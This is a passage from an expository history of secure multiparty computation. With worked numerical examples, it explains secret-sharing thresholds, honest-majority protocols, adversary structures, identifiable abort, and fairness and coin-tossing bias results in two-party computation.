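Addition works as it did for the fraud losses, where each of the three servers added its own shares without sending anything to the others. The first firm's loss of 3 was shared using the line 3 + 5x, which gave the shares 8, 13 and 18. The second firm's loss of 8 was shared using the line 8 + 2x, which gave the shares 10, 12 and 14.

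Multiplication starts the same way. The servers multiply their shares and get 80, 156 and 252 (leaving out the wrapping at 101). These are heights on the curve

(3 + 5x)(8 + 2x) = 24 + 46x + 10x².

At x = 0 the height is 24, which is the right product. But the curve is now a parabola, which takes three points to determine. Recovering the 24 therefore takes all three servers, although any two could have recovered the 3 or the 8. The three servers calculate 3 × 80 − 3 × 156 + 252 = 24.

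The same thing happens in larger groups. Hiding a secret from t corrupted parties takes a polynomial of degree t. The product of two such polynomials has degree 2t, so determining it takes 2t + 1 correct shares. The method therefore works only if n is at least 2t + 1, meaning that a majority of the parties are honest, even when the corrupted parties report their shares truthfully.

Another multiplication would raise the degree again, so the servers reduce it to t after each one. In the example, this means dropping the 10x² and keeping the line 24 + 46x. Each server's height on that line is a fixed combination of the three old shares, which the servers can compute privately because it requires only addition and multiplication by known numbers. The slope of 46 would still reveal something about the original lines, so the servers first add random curves that pass through 0 at x = 0, which randomize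 the slope without changing the 24.

Ben-Or and colleagues point out that no other method can protect against corruption of half the parties or more without relying on a computationally hard problem. Suppose Alice and Bob each hold a bit and want to learn only the OR of their bits, which is 1 if at least one of the bits is 1. If Bob holds a 1, the result is 1 whatever Alice holds, so the conversation must not depend on her bit. Likewise, if Alice holds a 1, the conversation must not depend on Bob's bit.

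The probability of any conversation that can occur when both hold a 1 is the product of two factors, one for the messages Alice chose and one for the messages Bob chose. Each factor depends only on that person's bit and what the other has said. Since changing Alice's bit leaves the product the same, her factor is the same for 0 and 1, and so is Bob's. The conversation is therefore just as likely when both hold a 0, and neither of them can learn the result from it. Alice and Bob can avoid this only through something like oblivious transfer, where the conversation contains the missing information but extracting it takes too long. The same limit holds for n parties, because a larger group can be divided into two halves.

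### One false share among four

Malicious parties can also lie about their shares. The three firms' losses totaled 20, on the line 20 + 11x. With a fourth server, the shares of the total are 31, 42, 53 and 64. Suppose the third server reports 61 instead of 53.

The first, second and fourth shares still lie on the line 20 + 11x. Any other line crosses this one at most once, so it can pass through at most one true share and the false one. The true line is therefore the only one through three of the four points, so anyone who sees the four reports can find it, read off the total and identify the liar.

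With only three servers, the reports are 31, 42 and 61, and every pair of them gives a different line:

| Servers believed | Line | Total | Server accused |
|---|---|---|---|
| First and second | 20 + 11x | 20 | Third |
| First and third | 16 + 15x | 16 | Second |
| Second and third | 4 + 19x | 4 | First |

The first server can rule out a total of 4 because its own 31 is correct. But it can't tell whether the second or the third server is lying, so it is in the same position as the lieutenant who heard "attack" from one person and "retreat" from another.

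For larger groups, the true polynomial passes through at least n − t of the reported points. A wrong polynomial of degree t passes through at most 2t of them, because it meets the true one in at most t places and the liars can add at most t more points. The true polynomial is sure to fit the most points only if n − t is greater than 2t, so n must be at least 3t + 1. Asharov and Lindell (2011), in *A Full Proof of the BGW Protocol for Perfectly-Secure Multiparty Computation*, explain this in terms of error-correcting codes, which are used to repair damaged data. Shares on a polynomial of degree t form a codeword in which (n − t − 1)/2 errors can be corrected, and this is at least t when fewer than a third of the parties lie.

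Multiplication makes this harder, because correcting t errors on a product of degree 2t would take 4t + 1 parties. Ben-Or and colleagues reduced this to 3t + 1 by having each party share its own shares and their product, and letting the others check that the product is correct. Their original paper, a short conference version, omitted many proofs. Asharov and Lindell published the first full proof more than twenty years later, and had to add a new step to the multiplication protocol for cases where between a quarter and a third of the parties are corrupted.

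The party that shares a secret, the dealer, may also be corrupted and hand out shares that don't lie on any polynomial of the right degree. To prevent this, the dealer gives each party a row and a column from a grid of numbers generated by a polynomial in two variables. Each party's row crosses every other party's column, so any two parties can compare the numbers they hold where these cross. If the numbers differ, the dealer has to settle the dispute in public. An honest dealer never has to publish anything the corrupted parties don't already know.

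The two 1988 protocols have the same threshold, t < n/3, but slightly different guarantees. The protocol by Ben-Or and colleagues has no chance of error, while the one by Chaum and colleagues uses random spot checks, which a cheat has a tiny chance of passing.

### From one third to one half

Part of the one-third limit would apply however the protocols were designed. If the parties could compute every function securely, they could also agree on a commander's order, which three parties cannot do when one is a traitor. A broadcast channel removes this obstacle, so it was natural to guess that adding one would raise the threshold to one half.

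But Chaum and colleagues argued that it would not. A shared secret has to remain hidden from any coalition of the permitted size, so the coalition can always invent shares that fit a different secret. Once a third of the parties may be lying, those who complain about a dealer could be liars or honest victims, and the messages are consistent with either. Ben-Or and colleagues also proved that no error-free protocol can handle every function at t ≥ n/3, even with broadcast. According to Rabin and Ben-Or's *Verifiable Secret Sharing and Multiparty Protocols with Honest Majority* (1989), results like these led many researchers to conjecture that protocols for the range between one third and one half had to rely on a computationally hard problem after all.

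Rabin and Ben-Or showed that it doesn't, as long as the parties accept a tiny chance of error. They made shares hard to forge. The dealer gives the third server a random tag y along with its share s, and gives the first server a check vector made up of a random nonzero number b and the sum c = s + by. When the third server reports its share, it must also report the tag, and the first server checks that s + by equals c.

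If the share is 53, its tag is 20 and b is 7, then c is 53 + 7 × 20 = 193, which becomes 92 after wrapping at 101. To report 61 instead, the third server needs a tag y for which 61 + 7y also gives 92 after wrapping. Only 91 works, but the server doesn't have b. Each of the 100 possible values of b requires a different tag, so a guess has a 1 in 100 chance of being right. With an 80-digit prime instead of 101, the chance is practically zero. b and c give the first server no information about the share, because every possible share fits with exactly one tag.

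The first server can now throw out the false 61 and use 31 and 42 to recover the total of 20. The honest parties need only t + 1 good shares, which any honest majority has, and no longer have to outvote the false ones.

An honest dealer can hand out tags and check vectors over private channels. Broadcast is needed because a corrupted dealer might give an honest server a tag that doesn't match the other servers' check vectors, so that they later reject its genuine share. The dealer therefore makes several tags and check vectors for the same share, for example 40 of each. The server with the tags picks 20 check vectors at random, and the server holding them reveals those 20. If they all match, the first server assumes that at least one of the remaining 20 will too, which is enough for its share to count. This is wrong only if the 20 it picked were all good and the other 20 all bad, which has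 a chance of about 1 in 138 billion. The servers reveal check vectors and make complaints over the broadcast channel because, if they did so privately, they could send different messages to different participants, and the group would have the lieutenants' problem again.

Multiplication also needs a new safeguard, because with n = 2t + 1, recovering a product takes every share and leaves none to correct a false one. Rabin and Ben-Or solved this, and so did Beaver (1990) in *Multiparty Protocols Tolerating Half Faulty Processors*. Beaver's method, presented in 1989, works directly on large numbers instead of single bits.

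In Beaver's protocol, a party that has shared a, b and c has to prove that c = ab. It shares many random pairs r and s, along with the products d = (a + r)(b + s). The group chooses half of these at random, reveals a + r, b + s and d, and checks the multiplication. The random r and s hide a and b. For each of the others, the group reveals r and s and computes shares of

d − rb − sa − rs,

which equals ab if the party has been honest. This takes only additions and multiplications by known numbers, so nobody has to reveal a or b. The group then subtracts the result from c and checks that the difference is 0. For the first server's shares of 8 and 10, with r = 2 and s = 5, d is 10 × 15 = 150, and 150 − 20 − 40 − 10 gives the correct product, 80.

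If a party fails a test or goes silent, the others disqualify it and carry on, with one fewer possible cheat among them. Disqualification takes t + 1 complaints, so a coalition of t can't disqualify an honest party.

*Efficient Multiparty Computations with Dishonest Minority* showed that one of the building blocks in Rabin and Ben-Or's 1989 protocol is not secure if the adversary decides whom to corrupt while the protocol is running. The paper also supplied a replacement, so the threshold of one half still holds.

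### The thresholds side by side

Without broadcast or signatures, parties can still compute some functions securely when between one third and one half of them are corrupted. According to *Characterization of Secure Multiparty Computation Without Broadcast* (2021), when all n parties receive the same result and t of them are corrupted, they can compute exactly those functions for which any n − 2t parties can choose inputs that fix the result. With three parties and one corrupted, n − 2t is 1, so they can compute OR, because any one party can make the result 1, but they cannot compute XOR or toss a fair coin.

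The table covers malicious parties and the guarantees available for every function unless it says otherwise. The unconditional results assume private channels.

| Corrupted parties | With a broadcast channel | Without one |
|---|---|---|
| t < n/3 | Full security, unconditional, no chance of error | The same |
| t < n/2 | Full security, unconditional, tiny chance of error | Full security only for functions whose result any n − 2t parties can fix; with signatures set up beforehand, every function, but computational |
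| t < n | Security with abort, computational | Security with abort, computational |

For semi-honest parties, the limits are higher. Privacy is unconditional up to one half, and computational for any number of corrupted parties.

The entries in the last row come from a variant of the 1987 protocol. *How to Solve any Multi-Party Protocol Problem* explains that Goldreich and colleagues' result either requires an honest majority or lets dishonest parties stop the computation, though the others will see who did it. A broadcast channel matters less here because the parties can use a substitute that either delivers the same message to everyone or makes everyone stop.

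When at least a third but fewer than half of the parties are corrupted, they give up only absolute certainty if they have a broadcast channel and a protocol designed for that level of corruption. But the table shows the best that any protocol can do at each level, and a group has to choose its protocol before it knows how many members are corrupted. For example, if seven parties use the error-correcting protocol, they share their secrets on polynomials of degree 2, so three colluders can read everything even though they are less than half of the group.

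Once a majority of the parties is corrupted, a protocol that relies on an honest majority can lose privacy and correctness as well as fairness. If it has five parties and tolerates two corrupted ones, three colluders hold enough shares to rebuild every input, and the two honest parties may have no way of knowing that anyone has read their data. In Beaver's protocol, three complaints are also enough to disqualify an honest party. If the colluders do this while the parties are entering their data, a default value replaces that party's input. Ishai, Katz and colleagues (2010), in *On Achieving the "Best of Both Worlds" in Secure Multiparty Computation*, call such protocols "completely insecure" once the majority is corrupted.

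Protocols from the last row of the table avoid this, because they keep the data private and the result correct even if only one party is honest. But they give up fairness and guaranteed delivery, even when only one party is corrupted. In a group of a hundred, that party can prevent the other ninety-nine from getting the result.

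## 1997–2011: unequal parties, and why no protocol is best on both sides of one half

The thresholds of one third and one half depend only on the number of corrupted parties, as if any group of parties were equally likely to work together, which is rarely true in practice. Four servers may have the same owner while three others have no connection to anyone, and a protocol based only on the number of corrupted parties can't account for this.

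### Naming the coalitions

Hirt and Maurer (1997), in *Complete Characterization of Adversaries Tolerable in Secure Multi-Party Computation*, replaced the number t with a list of the coalitions a protocol must survive. A protocol that survives a coalition also survives any part of it, so the list can leave out any coalition contained in another. The adversary picks one coalition from the list, and the honest parties may never find out which.

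A list satisfies the condition Q2 if no two coalitions on it together include every party, and Q3 if no three do. As Fitzi, Hirt and Maurer explain in *General Adversaries in Unconditional Multi-party Computation*, the parties can compute every function with unconditional privacy against a semi-honest coalition if and only if the list satisfies Q2. Against a malicious coalition, Q2 gives full security if the parties have a broadcast channel and accept a tiny chance of error. Q3 gives full security without broadcast or any chance of error.

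The old thresholds are special cases. If the list contains every group of t parties, two groups can cover everyone when 2t ≥ n, so Q2 means t < n/2. Similarly, Q3 means t < n/3. If two listed coalitions cover the whole group, Alice can run one coalition's programs while Bob runs the rest. A fully secure protocol would then let them toss a fair coin, which Cleve proved impossible.

### Seven servers, four with one owner

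Suppose seven servers, A to G, use a protocol that tolerates any three corrupted parties. One company owns A, B, C and D, and the other three are independent. The company holds four shares of every secret, enough to read them all, so one dishonest owner defeats the protocol.

Most of the groups that "any three" does cover are less worrying. Of the 35 groups of three, 30 combine one or two of the company's servers with outsiders. Hackers who broke into servers separately might end up with such a group, but a dishonest owner would use all four of the company's servers.

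The seven can add the company's four servers to their list if they drop the coalition of the three outsiders, E, F and G. Those two coalitions together include everyone, which Q2 forbids. The other 34 groups of three can stay. *Compact Adversary Structures* (Hirt, 2016) treats it as a general rule that adding a large coalition removes any small ones incompatible with it.

Shamir's scheme can implement the new list if the servers get unequal numbers of shares. The company's servers, A, B, C and D, get two each, the outsiders, E, F and G, get three each, and any nine of the 17 shares can rebuild a secret. The company has only eight shares, and any three servers that include one of the company's have at most eight. The three outsiders have nine, so they can now read everything if they collude.

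Other lists allow different guarantees:

| Coalitions the seven want to survive | Can two cover everyone? | Can three? | Full security for every function |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any two servers | No | No | Yes, without broadcast or error |
| Any three servers | No | Yes | Yes, with broadcast and a tiny chance of error |
| The company's four, or any one outsider | No | No | Yes, without broadcast or error |
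| The company's four together with any one outsider | No | Yes | Yes, with broadcast and a tiny chance of error |
| The company's four, or all three outsiders | Yes | Yes | No |

In the fourth row, five of the seven servers may be corrupted, while an honest majority allows only three. The protocol still works because at least two of the three outsiders are always honest, so the outsiders can run a three-party protocol among themselves while the company's servers only supply data. But the same protocol fails if two servers, F and G, collude. The number of corrupted parties is therefore a poor measure of the risk unless we also know which ones they are.

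### Building a protocol from a list

Hirt and Maurer showed how to construct a protocol for any list that satisfies Q2. If the list has only two coalitions, some party belongs to neither, and the group can trust that party. For a longer list, they divide the coalitions into three piles and build a smaller protocol for each pair of piles. Each smaller protocol simulates one party in an ordinary three-party computation that tolerates one cheat. Whichever coalition is corrupted, its pile is in two of the three pairs, so two of the three simulated parties behave honestly.

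In the fourth row of the table, the largest coalitions are ABCDE, ABCDF and ABCDG, and each forms its own pile. Only G is outside both ABCDE and ABCDF, so G plays one imaginary party. F and E play the others, which gives the three-outsider protocol again.

The lists can be very long, and some need very long protocols. For even n, Hirt counts at least 2 to the power of 2^(n/2 − 1) different lists that satisfy Q2 but would violate it if another coalition were added. No protocol can work for two of these lists, because it would then tolerate the coalitions on both, which would violate Q2. There are too few short protocols for every list to have its own, so some lists need a protocol at least 2^(n/2 − 1) bits long. For 100 parties, that is about 560 trillion bits. Lists that differ from a simple threshold by only a few coalitions, like the one with the company's four servers, need much shorter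 protocols.

A list can also specify what each party might do. Fitzi and colleagues distinguish parties that may lie from parties that may only read what passes through them. Three parties with one possible liar can't compute every function without a broadcast channel, but they can if everyone knows that the first party never lies, even if it may read what passes through it. The same distinction reduces how much the parties must trust a referee. A curious referee who follows the rules can help a group with many cheats, and learns nothing about the honest parties' data unless the cheats help it.

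### Delivery against privacy

Protocols differ in how badly they fail if the corrupted coalition isn't on the list. Suppose seven machines count the votes in an election. With an honest-majority protocol, three corrupted machines can do no harm, but four can read every ballot. With a protocol that provides only security with abort, even six corrupted machines learn only what they can infer from the total, but any one machine can stop the count.

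In 2006, Ishai, Kushilevitz and colleagues asked in *On Combining Privacy with Guaranteed Output Delivery in Secure Multiparty Computation* whether one protocol could provide full security when few parties are corrupted and security with abort when more are. They considered security with abort almost useless for large groups, since it would let any voter disrupt an election. The 2010 "best of both worlds" paper by Ishai and colleagues settled the question for general functions by showing that a protocol can combine full security against t corrupted parties with security with abort against s corrupted parties only if t + s < n.

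The reason is easiest to see when the parties seal a secret together and open it later. Full security against t corrupted parties requires that the other n − t can open the secret without their help. Security with abort against s corrupted parties requires that no s parties can read it early. A protocol can't meet both requirements if s is at least n − t, because any n − t parties hold enough shares to open the secret, and they could use those shares early if they were corrupted.

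This is the limit on secret sharing again, where the thresholds for secrecy and recovery add up to n − 1. Cleve's theorem also keeps t below one half, which leaves seven parties with four best pairs:

| Full security against (t) | Security with abort against (s) | Shares needed to rebuild a secret | Corrupted parties needed to stop the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| 2 | 4 | 5 | 3 |
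| 1 | 5 | 6 | 2 |
| 0 | 6 | 7 | 1 |

A group can choose a row by changing k in the Goldreich, Micali and Wigderson protocol. If officials can rerun an election, the third row may suit them better than the first, because a stopped count is easier to notice than a ballot leak.

### Getting a second answer

Sealing a secret and opening it later is an ongoing computation, and the parties hold shares of the secret in between. In a one-shot computation, they enter their data once and get one result. Some cryptographers, including Beerliová-Trubíniová, Fitzi and colleagues in *MPC vs. SFE*, use the name "secure function evaluation" only for this simpler task. A one-shot computation stores no secret, so the limit needs a different proof.

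Ishai, Kushilevitz and colleagues used a small guessing game in which Alice and Carol each hold a 0, 1 or 2. Bob learns Carol's number if it matches Alice's, and otherwise learns only that the numbers differ. The protocol has to provide full security against one corrupted party and privacy against two, so t + s = 3, which is not less than n.

If Alice and Bob collude, they are entitled to one guess at Carol's number. But if Alice quits, full security requires Bob and Carol to finish without her, using some number in place of hers. At some round, Alice and Bob may already be able to tell whether their guess was right, while Bob and Carol can't yet work out Alice's number. If Alice quits then and Bob carries on as if he were honest, the replacement number will sometimes differ from hers, which gives Bob the result of a second guess. Carol's number has only three possible values, so two different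 guesses always reveal it.

If Bob and Carol are the pair who get ahead, Carol can quit instead. The protocol can't avoid this by giving Bob and Carol enough information to continue with Alice's real number, because they might be the corrupted pair.

The argument depends on a clear jump in knowledge from one round to the next. A longer protocol could release the information in tiny steps, so the argument ruled out only protocols with a fixed number of rounds. The 2010 proof also covers protocols with many rounds.

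### A majority that only reads

The limit has an exception for one-shot functions. Ishai, Kushilevitz and colleagues constructed a protocol for these functions that is fully secure against any malicious minority and against any number of semi-honest parties. With seven parties, it tolerates up to three malicious ones or six semi-honest ones.

The parties first use a protocol that is secure with abort to compute shares of the result, which a minority can neither read nor forge. If this works, they exchange the shares and rebuild the result. If somebody aborts, they start again from their original data with an honest-majority protocol. Semi-honest parties never abort, so the riskier second protocol never runs. A malicious minority can force the switch, but it has learned nothing by then, and the second protocol is secure against it.

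A malicious majority can also force the switch and then read everyone's data, so the exception depends on the majority being unwilling to break the rules openly. It doesn't extend to ongoing computations, because semi-honest parties can pool their shares to read a sealed secret early.

### Fairness without delivery

Full security includes both fairness and guaranteed output delivery, but a group without a broadcast channel may be able to achieve fairness and not guaranteed output delivery. Cohen and Lindell prove this for three parties who each enter a bit and want to learn the majority value.

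If three parties were guaranteed to get the result of a majority computation, they could build a broadcast channel. A sender would give a bit to the two receivers, and all three would enter it into the computation. One lying receiver couldn't change the result, and a lying sender couldn't leave the receivers with different bits. But the Byzantine generals problem showed that three parties can't have such a channel when one may lie.

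They can still compute the majority fairly. Before entering any data, they try to set up signatures. If somebody disrupts the setup, everyone stops, and nobody has learned anything. Otherwise, the signatures replace the broadcast channel. The same approach turns any fair protocol that uses broadcast into a fair protocol that doesn't.

Cohen and Lindell show that 110 of the 256 functions from three input bits to one output bit, including majority, can't be computed with guaranteed output delivery without broadcast. OR is one of 16 that can, even if two of the three parties are corrupted. If the fair protocol stops, the honest parties announce 1, which any corrupted party could have forced by entering a 1.

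### Finding out who stopped the computation

For most other functions, the honest parties can't carry on after a stoppage unless they know whom to exclude. A protocol has identifiable abort if, whenever it fails, all the honest parties agree on at least one party that is corrupted. Goldreich and colleagues' 1987 protocol already had this property, but many faster ones don't. In 2014, Ishai, Ostrovsky and Zikas pointed out in *Secure Multi-Party Computation with Identifiable Abort* that one party could keep stopping those protocols without being accused.

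Their method of sealing a message shows how a protocol can assign blame. Each party starts with a random string and a signature on it that the party couldn't have produced itself. It seals a message by broadcasting the message masked by the string, and opens it by broadcasting the string and the signature. If the signature is missing or wrong, everyone knows who is responsible.

Cohen and Lindell show that once a third of the parties may be corrupted, they need broadcast to compute every function with identifiable abort, where a protocol that stops must name a cheater. Without broadcast, two parties can each blame the other. Cohen, Doerner and colleagues, in *Secure Multiparty Computation with Identifiable Abort via Vindicating Release*, report that known methods have substantially more overhead than protocols that stop without naming anyone, and propose a weaker version of identifiable abort.

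Once the honest parties identify the party that stopped the protocol, they can expel it, use a default value for its input and start again. If the protocol is fair, restarting is harmless because the expelled party learned nothing by stopping it.

This can take t + 1 attempts, which may mean hundreds in a large group. Cohen, Haitner and colleagues reduce the number by delegating the work to a small committee. Each party picks a bin at random, and the parties in the least crowded bin form the committee. If cheats crowd into one bin, that bin is less likely to be chosen. Only committee members can stop the computation, so the number of attempts depends on the size of the committee. The method works even if only 1% of the parties are honest, as long as the committee has a fair protocol to run.

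### Restarting as another draw

If the protocol isn't fair, the coalition can look at the result before deciding whether to stop. Each restart then gives the coalition another draw but removes one of its members.

Suppose seven parties toss a coin together, and a coalition of t of them wants heads. Whenever the coalition sees tails, one of its members quits, and the remaining parties expel that member and toss again. The coalition can do this t times, and the honest parties then toss a final coin by themselves. The result is tails only if all t + 1 tosses land tails.

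The honest parties can do better by first computing only shares of the result. A corrupted minority can't reconstruct the result from them, but a corrupted majority can until it has given up enough members to become a minority.

| Corrupted parties out of seven | Chance of heads if the coalition sees each result | Chance of heads with shares |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 50% |
| 2 | 87.5% | 50% |
| 3 | 93.8% | 50% |
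| 4 | 96.9% | 87.5% |
| 5 | 98.4% | 96.9% |
| 6 | 99.2% | 99.2% |

With private data, a coalition can also change its own inputs between attempts. Ishai, Kushilevitz and colleagues show that in the version with shares, a malicious majority learns no more than it could from t + 1 separate results. How much the extra results reveal depends on the function. In the guessing game, a second result can reveal Carol's number. In a yes-or-no vote, extra results reveal nothing new, because the coalition can subtract its own votes from the first total to learn how many honest voters said yes.

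Ballots therefore stay as private as the total allows, even against a malicious majority, but the coalition can still set the outcome precisely. Suppose there are eight voters, and two of the three honest ones vote yes. The five in the coalition learn this from the first count. One of them quits, and that voter's ballot defaults to no. If two of the remaining four then vote yes, the result is a tie.

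The company with four of the seven servers could use them in the same way. With equal shares, it can reject two coin tosses and get heads 87.5% of the time. If the others know who owns the four servers, they can expel all four as soon as one quits, which reduces the chance of heads to 75%. If each of the company's servers gets two shares and each of the other servers gets three, the company never sees a result in time to reject it, and the chance stays at 50%.

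## 2008–2026: functions that can be computed fairly, and the smallest possible bias

Until 2008, the belief that two parties could compute nothing of interest fairly had neither a proof nor a known counterexample. Gordon and colleagues then found several counterexamples, including the classic problem of two millionaires who want to know who is richer without revealing how much they own.

### Two millionaires

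Suppose Alice and Bob each own between 1 and 4 million dollars, in whole millions, and want to know whether Alice is richer. In this table, 1 means yes and 0 means no:

| | Bob owns 1 | Bob owns 2 | Bob owns 3 | Bob owns 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alice owns 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Alice owns 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Alice owns 3 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Alice owns 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

They start with a protocol that provides security with abort. It computes the answer without showing it to them and makes each of them a list with one entry per round. Alice's list has the answer in the round that matches her wealth and blanks everywhere else, and Bob's has it in the round that matches his. The protocol then splits every entry into two shares and gives Alice one and Bob the other, with tags that expose any altered share.

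In each round, Bob sends his share of Alice's entry, and then Alice sends her share of Bob's entry. If Alice owns 3 million, she gets blanks in rounds 1 and 2 and the answer in round 3. She learns nothing about Bob from the blanks, because their position depends only on her own wealth.

If Alice quits in round k and Bob doesn't have the answer yet, he assumes that she owns k million and works out the answer himself. If Bob quits in round k, Alice assumes that he owns k − 1 million, or 1 million if k is 1.

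Suppose Alice quits in round k after learning the answer. She must then own at most k million. If Bob owns less than k million, he already has the answer from an earlier round. Otherwise he owns at least k million, which is at least as much as she has, so the true answer is no. He assumes that she owns exactly k million and also gets no.

If she owns more than k million, she could also quit before learning the answer. If Bob owns less than k million, he has already learned that she is richer. Otherwise he announces that she isn't. Either way, he gets the answer he would have received if she had told a trusted party that she owned k million. She could always have told that lie, and she learns nothing from it. The same reasoning applies when Bob quits.

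The number of rounds grows with the number of possible inputs, so comparing fortunes of up to a million dollars to the nearest dollar would take a million rounds. With two possible inputs each, the table has a single 1 and is the same as the table for AND, so Alice and Bob can compute AND fairly in two rounds after the preliminary phase. Either of them can make the result 0 by entering 0, so they can't use AND to toss a fair coin, and computing it fairly doesn't contradict Cleve's theorem.

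### Functions that contain an XOR

Gordon and colleagues' protocol works for every function, over a reasonably small set of inputs, that has no embedded XOR. A function has an embedded XOR if two of Alice's inputs and two of Bob's give the results 0, 1, 1, 0, as XOR does. It would be natural to guess that these functions are all impossible to compute fairly, but Gordon and colleagues found one that isn't:

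| | Bob enters 1 | Bob enters 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Alice enters 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Alice enters 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Alice enters 3 | 1 | 1 |

The first two rows are an XOR. The protocol for this function has a secret round, unknown to both parties. If the secret round hasn't come yet, the next round has a 1 in 5 chance of being it. Before the secret round, Alice and Bob each receive the result for their own real input and a random input in place of the other's. From the secret round onwards, both receive the true result. If one of them quits, the other announces the last value he or she received.

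A cheat who quits before the secret round has learned nothing about the other party's input. Quitting later doesn't help, because both parties already have the result. Quitting in the secret round could give the cheat an advantage, but the cheat can't be sure which round that is.

Suppose Alice enters 1 and quits in round 1 if she sees a 0. If Bob's input is 1, the true result is 0, and she sees a 0 with probability 1/5 + 4/5 × 1/2 = 3/5. Bob has received nothing yet, so he picks a random input for Alice and announces the result, which is 1 with probability 2/3. The probability that Alice sees a 0 and Bob announces a 1 is therefore 3/5 × 2/3 = 2/5.

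Alice could produce the same outcome with a trusted party, so this does not count as successful cheating. With probability 1/5, she enters 1 honestly. Otherwise she makes up a random bit to stand for what she would have seen. If it is 0, she enters 2 a third of the time and 3 otherwise, either of which gives Bob a 1. So again, with probability 4/5 × 1/2 = 2/5, she has a 0 and Bob has a 1. The same method also gives the right probabilities when Bob's input is 2, which matters because she doesn't know his input. The extra input, 3, gives her enough freedom to do this.

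The protocol has to run long enough for the secret round to occur. With a 1 in 5 chance per round, it takes 249 rounds to reduce the probability of missing it to 2⁻⁸⁰. Gordon and colleagues proved that for any function with an embedded XOR, the number of rounds in a fair protocol must grow faster than the logarithm of the security parameter, which is roughly the length of the cryptographic keys. AND needs only two rounds after the preliminary phase, however long the keys are.

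### Which functions can be computed fairly

*Complete Characterization of Fairness in Secure Two-Party Computation of Boolean Functions* (Asharov, Beimel and colleagues, 2014) shows exactly which functions have fair protocols when both parties receive the same one-bit result. The test uses affine combinations of the rows or columns in the function's table of results. An affine combination of rows is the sum of the rows after each is multiplied by a number, where the numbers may be negative but must add up to 1. If oblivious transfer is possible, the function has a fully secure protocol if and only if some affine combination of the rows, or of the columns, consists entirely of 0s or entirely of 1s.

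AND has the rows (0, 0) and (0, 1). It passes with multipliers 1 and 0 because the first row is all 0s. The millionaires' table passes for the same reason, and the table with the embedded XOR passes because it has a row of 1s.

The rows of XOR are (0, 1) and (1, 0). Multiplying them by c and 1 − c and adding the results gives (1 − c, c), whose entries always add up to 1. The entries of (0, 0) add up to 0 and those of (1, 1) add up to 2, so no choice of c produces either one. The columns are the same as the rows, so XOR fails the test. On a graph, the rows are opposite corners of a square, and the line through them misses the other two corners, (0, 0) and (1, 1).

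A row of all 0s or all 1s lets Alice fix the result by herself. But Asharov and colleagues give an example in which neither party can fix the result alone and a fair protocol still exists. Its rows are (0, 0, 0, 1), (0, 0, 1, 1), (0, 1, 1, 0) and (1, 1, 0, 1). Subtracting the first row from the sum of the second and fourth gives (1, 1, 1, 1), and the multipliers −1, 1, 0 and 1 add up to 1.

The 2008 protocol isn't secure for this function. Suppose Bob picks his input at random from 1, 2 and 4, and reverses the result if he picked 1. With a trusted party, he would end up with a 1 exactly two thirds of the time, whatever Alice entered. In the 2008 protocol, Alice can enter 1, quit in round 1 if she sees a 1, and otherwise quit in round 2. This lowers Bob's probability of ending up with a 1 by a twelfth of the probability that round 1 is the secret round.

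The attack works because the value Bob holds just before the secret round depends on his input, and the true result gives Alice a hint about that input. Asharov and colleagues replaced this value with one fixed bit for all his inputs. Giving Bob less information protects him better, and this change is enough to cover every function that passes the test.

If a function fails the test, Alice and Bob could use a fair protocol for it to produce two correlated random bits. Each would pick an input at random, with suitable probabilities, and sometimes reverse the result, and neither could influence the other's bit. Later researchers extended Cleve's theorem to show that no fair protocol can produce such bits, so the function can't have a fair protocol.

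Almost all functions fail the test when Alice and Bob have equally many possible inputs, but almost all pass when the numbers differ. For example, three rows of two entries each are three points on a plane, and unless they lie on one line, their affine combinations cover the plane. The old belief was therefore close to the truth for functions with equally many inputs for each party, though the exceptions include some useful functions, such as AND and the millionaires' problem.

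The test also extends to larger groups of a fixed size in which at most half of the parties are corrupted. Such a group can compute a function with full security exactly when the function passes the test for every way of dividing the parties into two halves. Asharov and colleagues did not settle the question for some functions that give the two parties different bits.

### A coin with a secret round

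When Alice and Bob toss a coin, they can reduce the bias but not eliminate it. The majority protocol leaves a bias of about 0.4/√r after r rounds, while Cleve's theorem shows only that a cheater can always achieve at least 1/(8r + 2). In 2009, Moran and colleagues showed that a secret round can close almost all of this gap.

In the simpler version of their protocol, a preliminary phase picks the secret round from 1 to r, with each round equally likely. Before that round, Alice and Bob receive unrelated random bits. From that round onwards, they both receive the same random bit, which is the result. In each round Alice receives her bit first. If either quits, the other announces the last bit received.

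If Alice quits before the secret round, Bob announces a random bit that she knows nothing about. If she quits after it, he announces the result. Quitting helps her only in the secret round, when she has the result and Bob still holds an unrelated bit. She picks this round with probability at most 1/r, and even then Bob's random bit is the one she wants only half the time, so her bias is at most 1/(2r).

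If she wants Bob to announce 1, she can almost reach this limit by quitting the first time she sees a 0. If the secret round is i, Bob announces 1 with probability 1/2 + 1/2ⁱ⁺¹. Averaging over all r possible rounds gives a bias of (1 − 2⁻ʳ)/(2r).

Bob can't cheat in this version because he always learns the result after Alice. Moran and colleagues halved the bias by making the protocol choose at random, and in secret, who learns the result first. Their final bound is 1/(4r − c), where c is a constant that covers the extra rounds for the preparation. The table gives the bias in percentage points and ignores c:

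| Rounds | Majority protocol | Moran and colleagues | Cleve's minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 4.0 | 0.25 | 0.125 |
| 1,000 | 1.3 | 0.025 | 0.0125 |
| 10,000 | 0.4 | 0.0025 | 0.00125 |

Cleve's chain of default outputs helps explain the improvement. In Blum's protocol, the agreement between consecutive defaults jumps in a single step. In a protocol with a secret round, it rises by the same small amount in every round, so a cheater gains little by choosing one round over another.

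The remaining factor of two comes from the kind of cheat considered. In Cleve's proof, each cheat looks at one round chosen in advance, and the best of them gains about 1/(8r) against the final version of the protocol. A cheat who watches every round and quits at the first unwelcome bit gains about 1/(4r). Moran and colleagues left open whether a better protocol or a stronger attack could close this gap.

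### Why 1/√r had looked like the limit

In 1993, Cleve and Russell Impagliazzo proved that a cheating party with unlimited computing power can bias any r-round two-party coin toss by an amount of order 1/√r by quitting at the right time. This suggested that nobody could improve on the majority protocol by more than a constant factor.

Haitner, Makriyannis and Omri (2021), in *On the Complexity of Fair Coin Flipping*, explain how this attack works. The probability that the coin will land heads is 1/2 at the start and 0 or 1 at the end, and each message moves it up or down. Since the moves average to zero, their squares add up, on average, to the square of the total move, which is 1/4. With r messages, the average square is 1/(4r), so either a typical move is about 1/(2√r) or some moves are larger.

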